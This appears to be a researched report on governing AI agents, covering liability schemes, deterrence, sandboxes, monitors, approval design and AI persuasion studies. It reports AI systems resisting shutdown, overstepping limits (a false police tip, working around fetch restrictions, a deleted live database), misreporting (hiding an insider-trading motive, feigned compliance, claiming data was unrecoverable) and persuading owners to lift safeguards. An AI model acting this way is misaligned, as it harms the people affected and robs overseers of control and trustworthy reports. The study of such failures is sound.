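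A penalty works only if it falls on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can misbehave freely. If the twins share the same aims and don't mind which of them succeeds, the court has to punish both, because punishing only one leaves the other to carry on. Copies of an AI model could relate to each other in either way.

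The shutdown experiments described earlier provide a little evidence on how models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to shut down, rather than itself. Models that already resisted did so more after being told this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models may extend their concern to copies, but the support is weak because small changes of wording had large effects throughout those experiments.

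### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues' solution doesn't require anyone to decide where one AI agent ends and another begins. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would be the legal person, and the AI systems inside it would have no legal standing of their own. In the mug shop it would work like this:

1. The mug seller enters the company and her ownership of it in a public registry.
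2. She gives a managing agent the company's secret digital key.
3. The manager issues limited passes to other agents. One agent may read emails, and another may buy stock for up to $100.
4. When an agent places an order, the potter's software checks its pass against the registry. An order for $9,000 fails the check.
5. If something still goes wrong, investigators trace the pass back to the company and its owner.

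Web browsers already use much the same technology to check the identity of websites. Anything an agent does with a valid pass would count as the company's act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp could not, so its managing agent would have a strong reason to guard the key.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits him and fraudsters prefer to stay anonymous. The law would eventually have to require agents to carry credentials in significant dealings and businesses to check them. The owner's name could stay hidden from ordinary customers, as it does in a card payment, until investigators needed it.

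The weakest part of the proposal is its limit on owners' liability. Owners would normally lose no more than they had put into the company, a limit meant partly to encourage them to register. Courts could make exceptions, for example if an owner was negligent, ordered the wrongdoing or gave the company too little capital. But an A-corp with $20,000 would have the same incentive to post fake reviews as the company in the earlier example. Arbel and colleagues expect customers and suppliers to avoid poorly funded A-corps in important transactions, but this wouldn't protect the rivals, who never chose to deal with the company. They are open to wider liability if experience shows it is needed. A fixed minimum of capital or insurance would address the problem from the start.

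### Would an AI-run company respond to penalties?

Arbel and colleagues' central claim is that the law can influence AI agents through control over their resources. An agent pursues goals, and almost any goal requires resources, above all compute. If an agent's resources belong to an A-corp, a court can take them away, so an agent that understands this will avoid acts likely to lose it more resources than they gain. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that they treat software like people by saying that their argument doesn't assume AI systems feel fear or desire. The argument resembles the one that agents have a reason to resist shutdown, except that here the agent's need for resources makes it easier for the law to influence.

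Kolt is more doubtful, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". The two views are compatible, because an agent that doesn't value money for its own sake may still need it for something else. But a fine can deter the agent only if it expects to need the money later. If false advertising would sell the mugs, the agent whose only goal is to sell 200 old mugs by Friday has no reason to avoid a fine next year, after it has reached that goal. Penalties are more likely to influence an agent whose goal is to keep the shop profitable for years.

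Kolt also points out that agents often do harm through incompetence, whereas penalties work by changing motives. An agent that misreads a price list, for example, hasn't weighed a gain against a risk. The threat of a penalty might lead a managing agent to test its subordinates more carefully, but the managing agent would have to be competent enough to find the fault.

Another difficulty is that the profits belong to the human owner, who can withdraw them and leave the AI with nothing to protect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend some of the company's money on its own aims, as a kind of salary. The penalty would then deter the AI more, but the AI would have money for purposes that no human chose. Kolt cites Oliver's objection that an AI that cared about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries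 to solve. The most serious objection to the proposal is that making agents easier to punish could make them harder to shut down, because an AI that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist.

Arbel and colleagues also rely on competition, expecting A-corps that share their keys with the wrong agents to run out of money and those with coherent goals to survive. But an A-corp can have coherent goals and still be dishonest. If cheating pays more than the expected penalty, competition will favour A-corps that cheat well, just as bankruptcy favoured the cheats among the 100 self-funding agents in the earlier example.

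Experiments offer only indirect evidence. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, but their paper reports no results from it. Kolt cites a 2024 test in which the data scientist Max Woolf offered ChatGPT tips and threatened it with penalties to see whether its writing improved, with inconclusive results. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio and often traded illegally on inside information. It did so less often when its instructions described a higher risk of detection, as the deterrence formula predicts, but it also tended to hide the real reason for the trade from its manager.

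Concealment lowers p, the chance that the agent pays the penalty. If an agent that feared a penalty hid its actions well enough to halve p from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty needed in the example would double to $100,000. Penalties for agents would therefore require records that the agents can't alter, unlike the accounts in Lu and colleagues' simulated company.

An agent might also obey the law only until it was strong enough to ignore it, which safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". A-corps could make this easier by helping AI systems build up money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could watch and seize that money, that an agent with a lawful way to earn has less to gain from breaking the law, and that other A-corps would defend a system they profit from. These are good reasons to expect fewer ordinary offences, but they are much less convincing for an agent that could escape enforcement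 altogether, because p would then be close to zero and no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

If A-corps prospered, they might control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the gains from automation will probably go to a few AI companies, and that humans could tax A-corps and vote to restrict them. The second point assumes that humans would keep their political power while losing much of their economic power.

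### Should only humans be liable?

Many scholars would apply the law to people rather than to the AI. The law professor Jack Balkin, quoted by Arbel and colleagues, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. This approach avoids the problem of what an AI wants, and it gives no one an excuse to blame the software.

Penalising an owner for a harm she had no practical way to prevent can deter her from using the agent at all, although Arbel and colleagues object that it deters nobody. They are right only that it would not change her precautions. Suppose an agent earns its owner $5,000 a year but does an average of $8,000 of harm a year to strangers, which no affordable precaution would reduce. Under negligence law she has not been careless, so she pays nothing and keeps it running. Under strict liability, which applies without fault, she would lose $3,000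 a year, so she would have good reason to switch it off.

Strict liability still fails if the owner is bankrupt or impossible to find. Compulsory insurance and a registry of owners would help with both, and neither requires an AI to run a company. Victims could therefore get most of what A-corps offer them without A-corps. Only A-corps offer a direct influence on the AI's own choices, but that benefit has the least evidence behind it.

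### Agents that obey the law by design

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes instead that developers design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Officials could then not use agents to carry out illegal orders that human staff might refuse. The law would place duties directly on agents, which would not require giving them rights.

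The deterrence formula would not apply to such an agent, which would need no assets and would refuse to post the fake reviews even if nobody was likely to catch it. Its compliance would depend on its training, which can fail in the ways that shutdown training does. The agent could also get the law wrong, so the people behind it would still need to be liable for compensating anyone it harmed. Many laws are also vague or differ between countries. Kolt considers a simple rule against illegal conduct helpful but expects agents to need subtler guidance about how to interpret their instructions.

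The mug seller would lose some control over an agent like this, since it would sometimes refuse her orders. She would presumably accept a refusal to commit fraud, but she might object if the agent wrongly decided that an ordinary discount was illegal and she couldn't overrule it.

### Laws against AI personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots responsible for the damage they cause. The EU's new directive instead places liability on manufacturers and other businesses.

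Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. These laws prevent a company from arguing, as Air Canada did, that its software is a separate legal entity. But they don't specify whether the deployer or the provider should pay, or make either one easier for a victim to find.

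Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood also may not prevent A-corps, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through software, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law lets software control a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company, and would make owners and users responsible for the harm their systems do. That would rule out the A-corp, but raising a penalty above $20,000 would still not add deterrence for an owner who has only that much.

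## Can an agent's actions be limited in advance?

Most legal penalties come after an agent has done harm, but its owner can prevent some harms by setting limits on its actions before it starts work. As with spending caps, a limit that software enforces is more reliable than a written instruction. If the mug seller sets up the agent program to reject any refund above $40 that she hasn't approved, the limit holds even if the model obeys a contrary instruction hidden in a customer's complaint.

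Some safeguards use a second AI system to check each action before the program executes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of safeguard falls between an instruction and a fixed limit, because the model can't overrule the block but the classifier has to detect the danger first. A fixed rule is more reliable for a $40 limit, which needs only arithmetic. No fixed rule can determine whether an email to customers is misleading, so a person or another model has to check that.

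### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit all form submissions, and nothing else prevented the model from submitting one.

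The tip did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the tip, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes other incidents, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these incidents much less serious than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September, and found that they had minimal effect. Most were cases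 of what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence makes gaps in an agent's limits more dangerous, because the agent may keep trying until it finds one.

Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Switching off access works whether or not the training does, but it means Anthropic can't test its models on live websites for now.

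The report doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the report, but that is a fairly easy test because the company already knew about those cases.

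### A test of added safeguards

Li and colleagues measured how often an agent breaks an explicit restriction. Their test, ControlBench, has 900 tasks in six risk categories. Each task gives the agent a goal and a restriction, and the agent fails if it continues towards the forbidden result.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The researchers first ran it without added safeguards, then with two kinds of "skills", add-ons that shape how an agent works. SafeSkills are safety add-ons that anyone can download. AutoSkills chooses skills automatically and controls more of how the agent uses them. The table gives the share of tasks the agent failed, overall and in the two categories with the highest failure rates.

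| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The agent failed about 567 tasks without the add-ons, 522 with SafeSkills and 531 with AutoSkills. It often acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and then kept working towards the forbidden result in smaller steps. Someone who read only its messages could think it had complied.

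These rates do not show how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work. The researchers wrote the tasks using known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and kept those where the goal really conflicted with the restriction. They could also count an agent as failing if it only gave useful help towards the forbidden result. GPT-5.2 is also now several generations old.

The experiment also did not test hard limits. Li and colleagues propose, but have not built, a control layer that would check every tool request before the program executes it. Their results are a good reason not to rely on add-ons like those they tested, but are not evidence about an agent that has no password for the system it is supposed to leave alone.

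### Six limits for the mug shop

The mug seller could limit her agent in six ways. The table shows how each might apply to its three main jobs.

| Limit | Refunds | Supplier orders | Customer emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | A key that can refund past orders but can't send money elsewhere | A separate key that can pay three named suppliers | A login that can read and send emails but not delete them |
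| List of allowed tools | A tool that refunds one order, up to the price paid | An order form for mugs, and no web browser | A tool that replies to one customer at a time |
| Isolated environment | Trial refunds in a copy of the shop with fake money | Trial orders to a dummy supplier | Trial mailings to the owner's own inbox |
| Expiring credentials | A key that works only during shop hours | A key that works for one restocking run | Permission for a mailing that ends the same day |
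| Human approval | Any refund above $40 | Any new supplier, or any order above $100 | Any message to more than 20 people |
| Reversible actions | Refunds wait until evening before the money moves | Only suppliers that accept cancellations for a day | Messages wait ten minutes before they leave |

Minimum permissions, which engineers call "least privilege", also help when someone deceives the agent. A fraudster who persuades it to send him $200 gets nothing if its key can only refund real orders. But many services grant permissions in large bundles, so an agent that needs to read one order may get access to every customer's address. Owners also tend to add a permission when a task fails and forget to remove it.

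A list of allowed tools is safer than a list of forbidden actions because it also rules out whatever its author didn't think of. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia test listed forbidden actions but left out submitting forms. But even a short list of allowed tools achieves little if it includes a web browser, which can fill in almost any form. If the browser is logged in to the payment account, taking away the payment key won't stop the agent from making payments. The owner has to check every way the agent could bring about a result she wants to prevent.

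Isolation can fail because someone set it up wrongly. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no model had broken through a properly working barrier to reach outside systems. It also found several faulty set-ups that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. An owner can check for such faults by trying a few forbidden connections before the agent starts work.

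Expiring credentials protect an owner who forgets to turn something off. In the earlier example, a scheduling service was due to prompt the program at six o'clock to order more stock. If the ordering key had expired at five, that order would have failed even if the owner had forgotten about the service. The protection only works if the agent can't renew its own key, and even a key that lasts an hour gives it time to send hundreds of bad emails.

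### A deleted database

In July 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. Lemkin described the incident publicly as it unfolded. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

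Lemkin had only instructed the agent not to make changes, and its access still allowed it to delete the live data. A read-only database login would have prevented the deletion, as would separating the databases, which Replit did later. Lemkin avoided losing the data permanently only because the deletion was reversible.

Backups work only if the agent can't delete them too, and only for some kinds of harm. The mug seller can restore a deleted price list, but she can't take back an email sent to 400 customers or a customer's address that the agent has sent to a stranger. Actions like these need to be limited in advance.

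### Five levels of autonomy

An owner also has to decide how much the agent does without her. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role a person plays.

| Level | The person's role | What the agent does | Control the person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, and may suggest actions | Makes the plans and decides on every action |
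| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works on its own, but asks for advice | Can pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Chooses which actions need approval, and approves or rejects them |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything, and works around obstacles | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

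The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if it has to wait for a person before each action, and a simple one can work at level 5 if its task is narrow. The mug seller could also choose a different level for each job. She might write mailings with the agent, approve its large refunds and let it answer questions about delivery times on its own.

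Autonomy is also separate from the range of things an agent can do, which the essay calls agency. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a bank account may ask for approval before every step. Permissions and tool lists limit agency, and approval requirements limit autonomy. An owner who can't supervise an agent closely can compensate by giving it fewer tools.

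The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and would need a new certificate after changing its tools or surroundings. The certificate would give buyers useful information, but it can't guarantee how the agent's owner will behave. An owner who approves every request without reading it isn't really checking what the agent does. The essay recognises this problem when it concludes that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval first carry similar risks.

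### Approval requests and attention

In August 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, described an early version of Anthropic's browser agent that asked users before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. He doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about such risks, and thought the whole approach "doomed to failure".

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it also doesn't show whether they rejected the dangerous ones. Anthropic had earlier found that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, so some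 of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

A person can catch more of an agent's mistakes when asked to review fewer actions. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful, and the owner needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking everything would take more than eight hours, and if she grew so tired of it that she noticed only 30% of the harmful actions, she would stop 3. If the program instead sent her only the 100 riskiest actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, she would finish in 50 minutes. If she noticed 90% of those 8, she would stop about 7.

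That depends on choosing the right 100. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential, and that a misaligned one could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. It is therefore safer for the agent program to use fixed criteria for when to ask, such as the amount or the number of recipients. The program should also show the owner the amount and recipient taken directly from the request it is about to execute, because a summary written by the model could omit the detail that would have made her refuse.

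Approval becomes even harder when many agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that the demand for oversight can grow faster than people's ability to intervene. If one manager had to approve every large order from ten shops with five agents each, she could become a bottleneck even if she never got tired.

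### What limits cost

Every limit also blocks some useful work. If refunds above $40 need approval and the owner is asleep, a customer with a legitimate claim waits until morning. If the agent can buy from only three suppliers, it can't buy mugs from a fourth even if all three run out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls can block harmless actions, interrupt people unnecessarily and add complexity that creates new ways to fail. They would accept these drawbacks where a mistake could be serious or irreversible, and allow more freedom where little is at stake.

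Human involvement can also make an agent's work worse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of information so complex that a person who steps in introduces errors the agent would have avoided. It still concludes that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

But some limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. The shop's agent never needs to delete the customer list or pay a stranger, so forbidding these actions loses no sales. The owner can start with these limits, then decide for which other actions approval is worth the delay. Limits are hardest to set on actions that are usually useful but occasionally disastrous, such as emailing every customer at once.

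### Websites that refuse agents

The services an agent visits can also limit it. A website can forbid agents in its terms of use, or use a published file to ask automated programs to stay away. Like the rules an owner writes for her agent, these work only if the agent follows them. The website can also block known agents, or require a login or a test that is hard for software to pass. These measures often fail against an agent that works through a customer's own browser and account, because its visits look much like the customer's.

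A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is testing whether US courts will help websites keep agents out. Perplexity offers an agent that buys things on Amazon for its users. A lower court temporarily barred the agent from doing so with a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In their view, the user is the one who accesses the site.

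The judges also gave policy reasons, writing that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on September 10, so Perplexity's agent could continue to shop on Amazon.

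Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. That conclusion is too strong, because the court was only deciding whether to keep a temporary order, and a final judgment could differ. The court declined to order Perplexity to stay away, but it did not order Amazon to let Perplexity's agent in, so Amazon can presumably still try to block the agent by technical means.

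If other courts adopt this reasoning, the mug seller could send her agent to a supplier's website without the agent's maker breaking hacking laws, and her customers could send their agents to her shop on the same basis. She would still need her own technical limits to stop a customer's agent from placing 500 orders by mistake. And if the user counts as the visitor to a website, a supplier with a complaint about her agent has a stronger argument for holding her responsible.

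## Can an agent's influence on people be limited?

Permissions and spending caps limit what an agent can do with its own tools, but the agent can still persuade people to act for it. If the mug seller's agent can't pay a new supplier, it can send her good reasons to raise the limit. If she agrees, the payment goes through without any safeguard failing. Even an agent that can only exchange messages with its owner can affect the world this way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes persuasion as a threat to human control because an AI system could convince people to act for it before it was able to act alone.

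Persuasion is also hard to forbid, because no single message needs to break a rule. Suppose the agent emails the potter once a week for two months. Each email is polite and accurate. One praises his glazes, another mentions how fast the shop is growing, and after the eighth he agrees to supply $2,000 worth of mugs on credit. A filter that checks each email separately would find nothing to block. There may be nothing wrong with the emails, since human salespeople do the same.

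In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most proposed limits target manipulation. Honest persuasion can also be a problem for an agent's owner if a good argument leads her to remove a safeguard she turns out to need.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

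*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral chat. The expert humans were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

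| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | – | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | – | About 13 |

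The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to a human pace and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. Capping speed and length can therefore remove the advantage, but the models remain as persuasive as the best humans in the study.

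Readers cannot be relied on to notice false claims, so someone else has to check the facts. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured an action by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

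Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections that are months away, but an agent needs to convince its owner only long enough for them to approve a payment or cancel a shutdown.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

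Hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use had a much smaller effect than a single openly persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, randomly divided into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

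Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon also thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

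The mug seller's case is different because she already reads her agent's messages. A request to raise a spending limit is an open argument about a decision she has to make, so it resembles the 21-point conversation more than the covert one. She may also have no firm opinion about an unfamiliar supplier. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions closer to hers, such as purchases, and found people susceptible to manipulation, although the experiment had only 233 participants.

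### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What people can detect or enforce | What it misses | Legitimate speech it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether a message carries a label | Readers who see the label and are persuaded anyway | Very little |
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Recognisable tactics, such as a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye | Influence spread over many harmless messages | Warm or emotional conversation |
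| Training | False claims and refusals in tests | Accurate but one-sided arguments | Fiction and debating practice |
| Checks before sending | Wrong prices, invented facts and threats | The combined effect of many messages | Harmless messages that the check blocks by mistake |
| Caps on length, speed and audience | Exact numbers of words, minutes and recipients | One short message to the person who matters | Long lessons, and urgent notices to every customer |
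| Randomised audits | The average effect on opinions or actions | Small effects, and harm to a few unusual people | None directly |

### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, most of whom believed the labels. Messages labelled as AI-generated were still as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human expert. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar result when researchers told people that an AI model would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it still fell by about 9 points, not detectably less than without the notice.

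More specific warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before the conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulation during a conversation but complied less when warned as it happened.

Something has to recognise when to show a warning like that. This is difficult in general, but ordinary software can recognise the few requests the mug seller cares most about. Her agent program could show a warning whenever she is about to raise a limit, extend a credential or cancel a stop. It could also make her wait an hour before a higher limit takes effect, by which time she may find the agent's argument less persuasive.

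Labels are still worth having. They help people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human friend, and victims can learn from them what kind of complaint to make.

### Training and checks before sending

Training can make a model refuse to mislead people, and instructions can help too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

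A rule requiring accuracy still allows honest arguments, which is mostly a good thing. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade mainly through evidence, because it means people respond to reasons. *Just the Facts* found that a model was much less persuasive when told not to use evidence or reasoned argument. A general ban on persuasive output would therefore remove much of what makes a model useful, such as its ability to explain why a customer should get a smoke alarm. But an agent can mislead with accurate facts, for instance by listing a supplier's five good reviews and leaving out the bad one.

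A second AI model can check messages before they go out, but it will sometimes misjudge whether one is manipulative. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a week, of which 5 are manipulative. A check that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would block 4 manipulative emails and about 20 harmless ones. About five out of six blocked emails would therefore be harmless, and the owner would have to read every blocked email or let customers wait.

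### Caps on length and audience

The mug seller could also limit her agent to 100 words per email, one email per customer per week and 20 recipients per mailing. These caps would limit the damage from any campaign, including one that nobody recognised as manipulative.

Caps also block useful messages. If a batch of mugs cracks when filled with hot water, all 400 customers need to know at once, so the owner needs a way to lift the cap herself. In a tutoring service, a cap on session length could cut off a student in the middle of a problem. A cap on audience size does little to stop an agent from persuading its owner, who is only one person.

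### Audits by randomised trial

A randomised trial can detect influence that no single message reveals. The auditor randomly assigns some people to the agent and others to a neutral version, then compares what they believe or do afterwards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models this way, with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) offers a design for auditing shopping agents. Participants chose a book through either a search engine or an AI model, without knowing that a fifth of the products were sponsored.

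Detecting small effects requires very large trials. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, each group needs roughly 4 ÷ d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 points | About 90 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |

Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking about people's views beforehand. Still, if the mug seller split her 400 customers into two groups, she could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points. Providers have enough users to run such audits, and a regulator could require them to.

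An auditor should measure actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examined both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite such work as evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. The people in the trial also need to consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) studied the tactics of AI accounts that researchers had secretly used to debate people on Reddit. That experiment was later discontinued.

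### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that law matters especially here. When a system causing informational harm could have been stopped but wasn't, people usually lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop it, whereas with agentic systems they usually lacked the technical capacity. Two language models classified the incidents, so the breakdown is approximate.

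Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if a case meets four conditions:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
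4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If the mug seller's agent falsely told a customer that only two mugs were left, it would probably meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because buying an unwanted mug is not a significant harm. Ordinary consumer law would help that customer more. A chatbot that imitated a relative's voice to steal someone's savings could meet all four.

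The ban covers manipulation that nobody intended. The guidelines note that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques earn it better ratings from people. A label is not a complete defence, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The guidelines also suggest that the ban could apply to a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test, if significant harm is likely.

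Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. Violations are hard to prove because the authority has to link a technique used in a private conversation to a changed decision and then to the harm, and the person affected may not know that anything happened. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, so ordinary advertising and argument are still allowed, and an agent may still make an honest case for leaving it switched on.

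### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, concentrate on emotional dependence. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage dependence that damages users' real relationships, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their interests (Guo, *New Rules on Human-like AI Services Take Effect*, 2026). When users show signs of dependence, the provider must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up window, that they are talking to AI (Hong Kong China News Agency, *China Brings Rules on Human-like AI into Force*, 2026).

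An earlier draft of China's rules required a reminder to take a break after two hours, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). It also barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who wanted to leave, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

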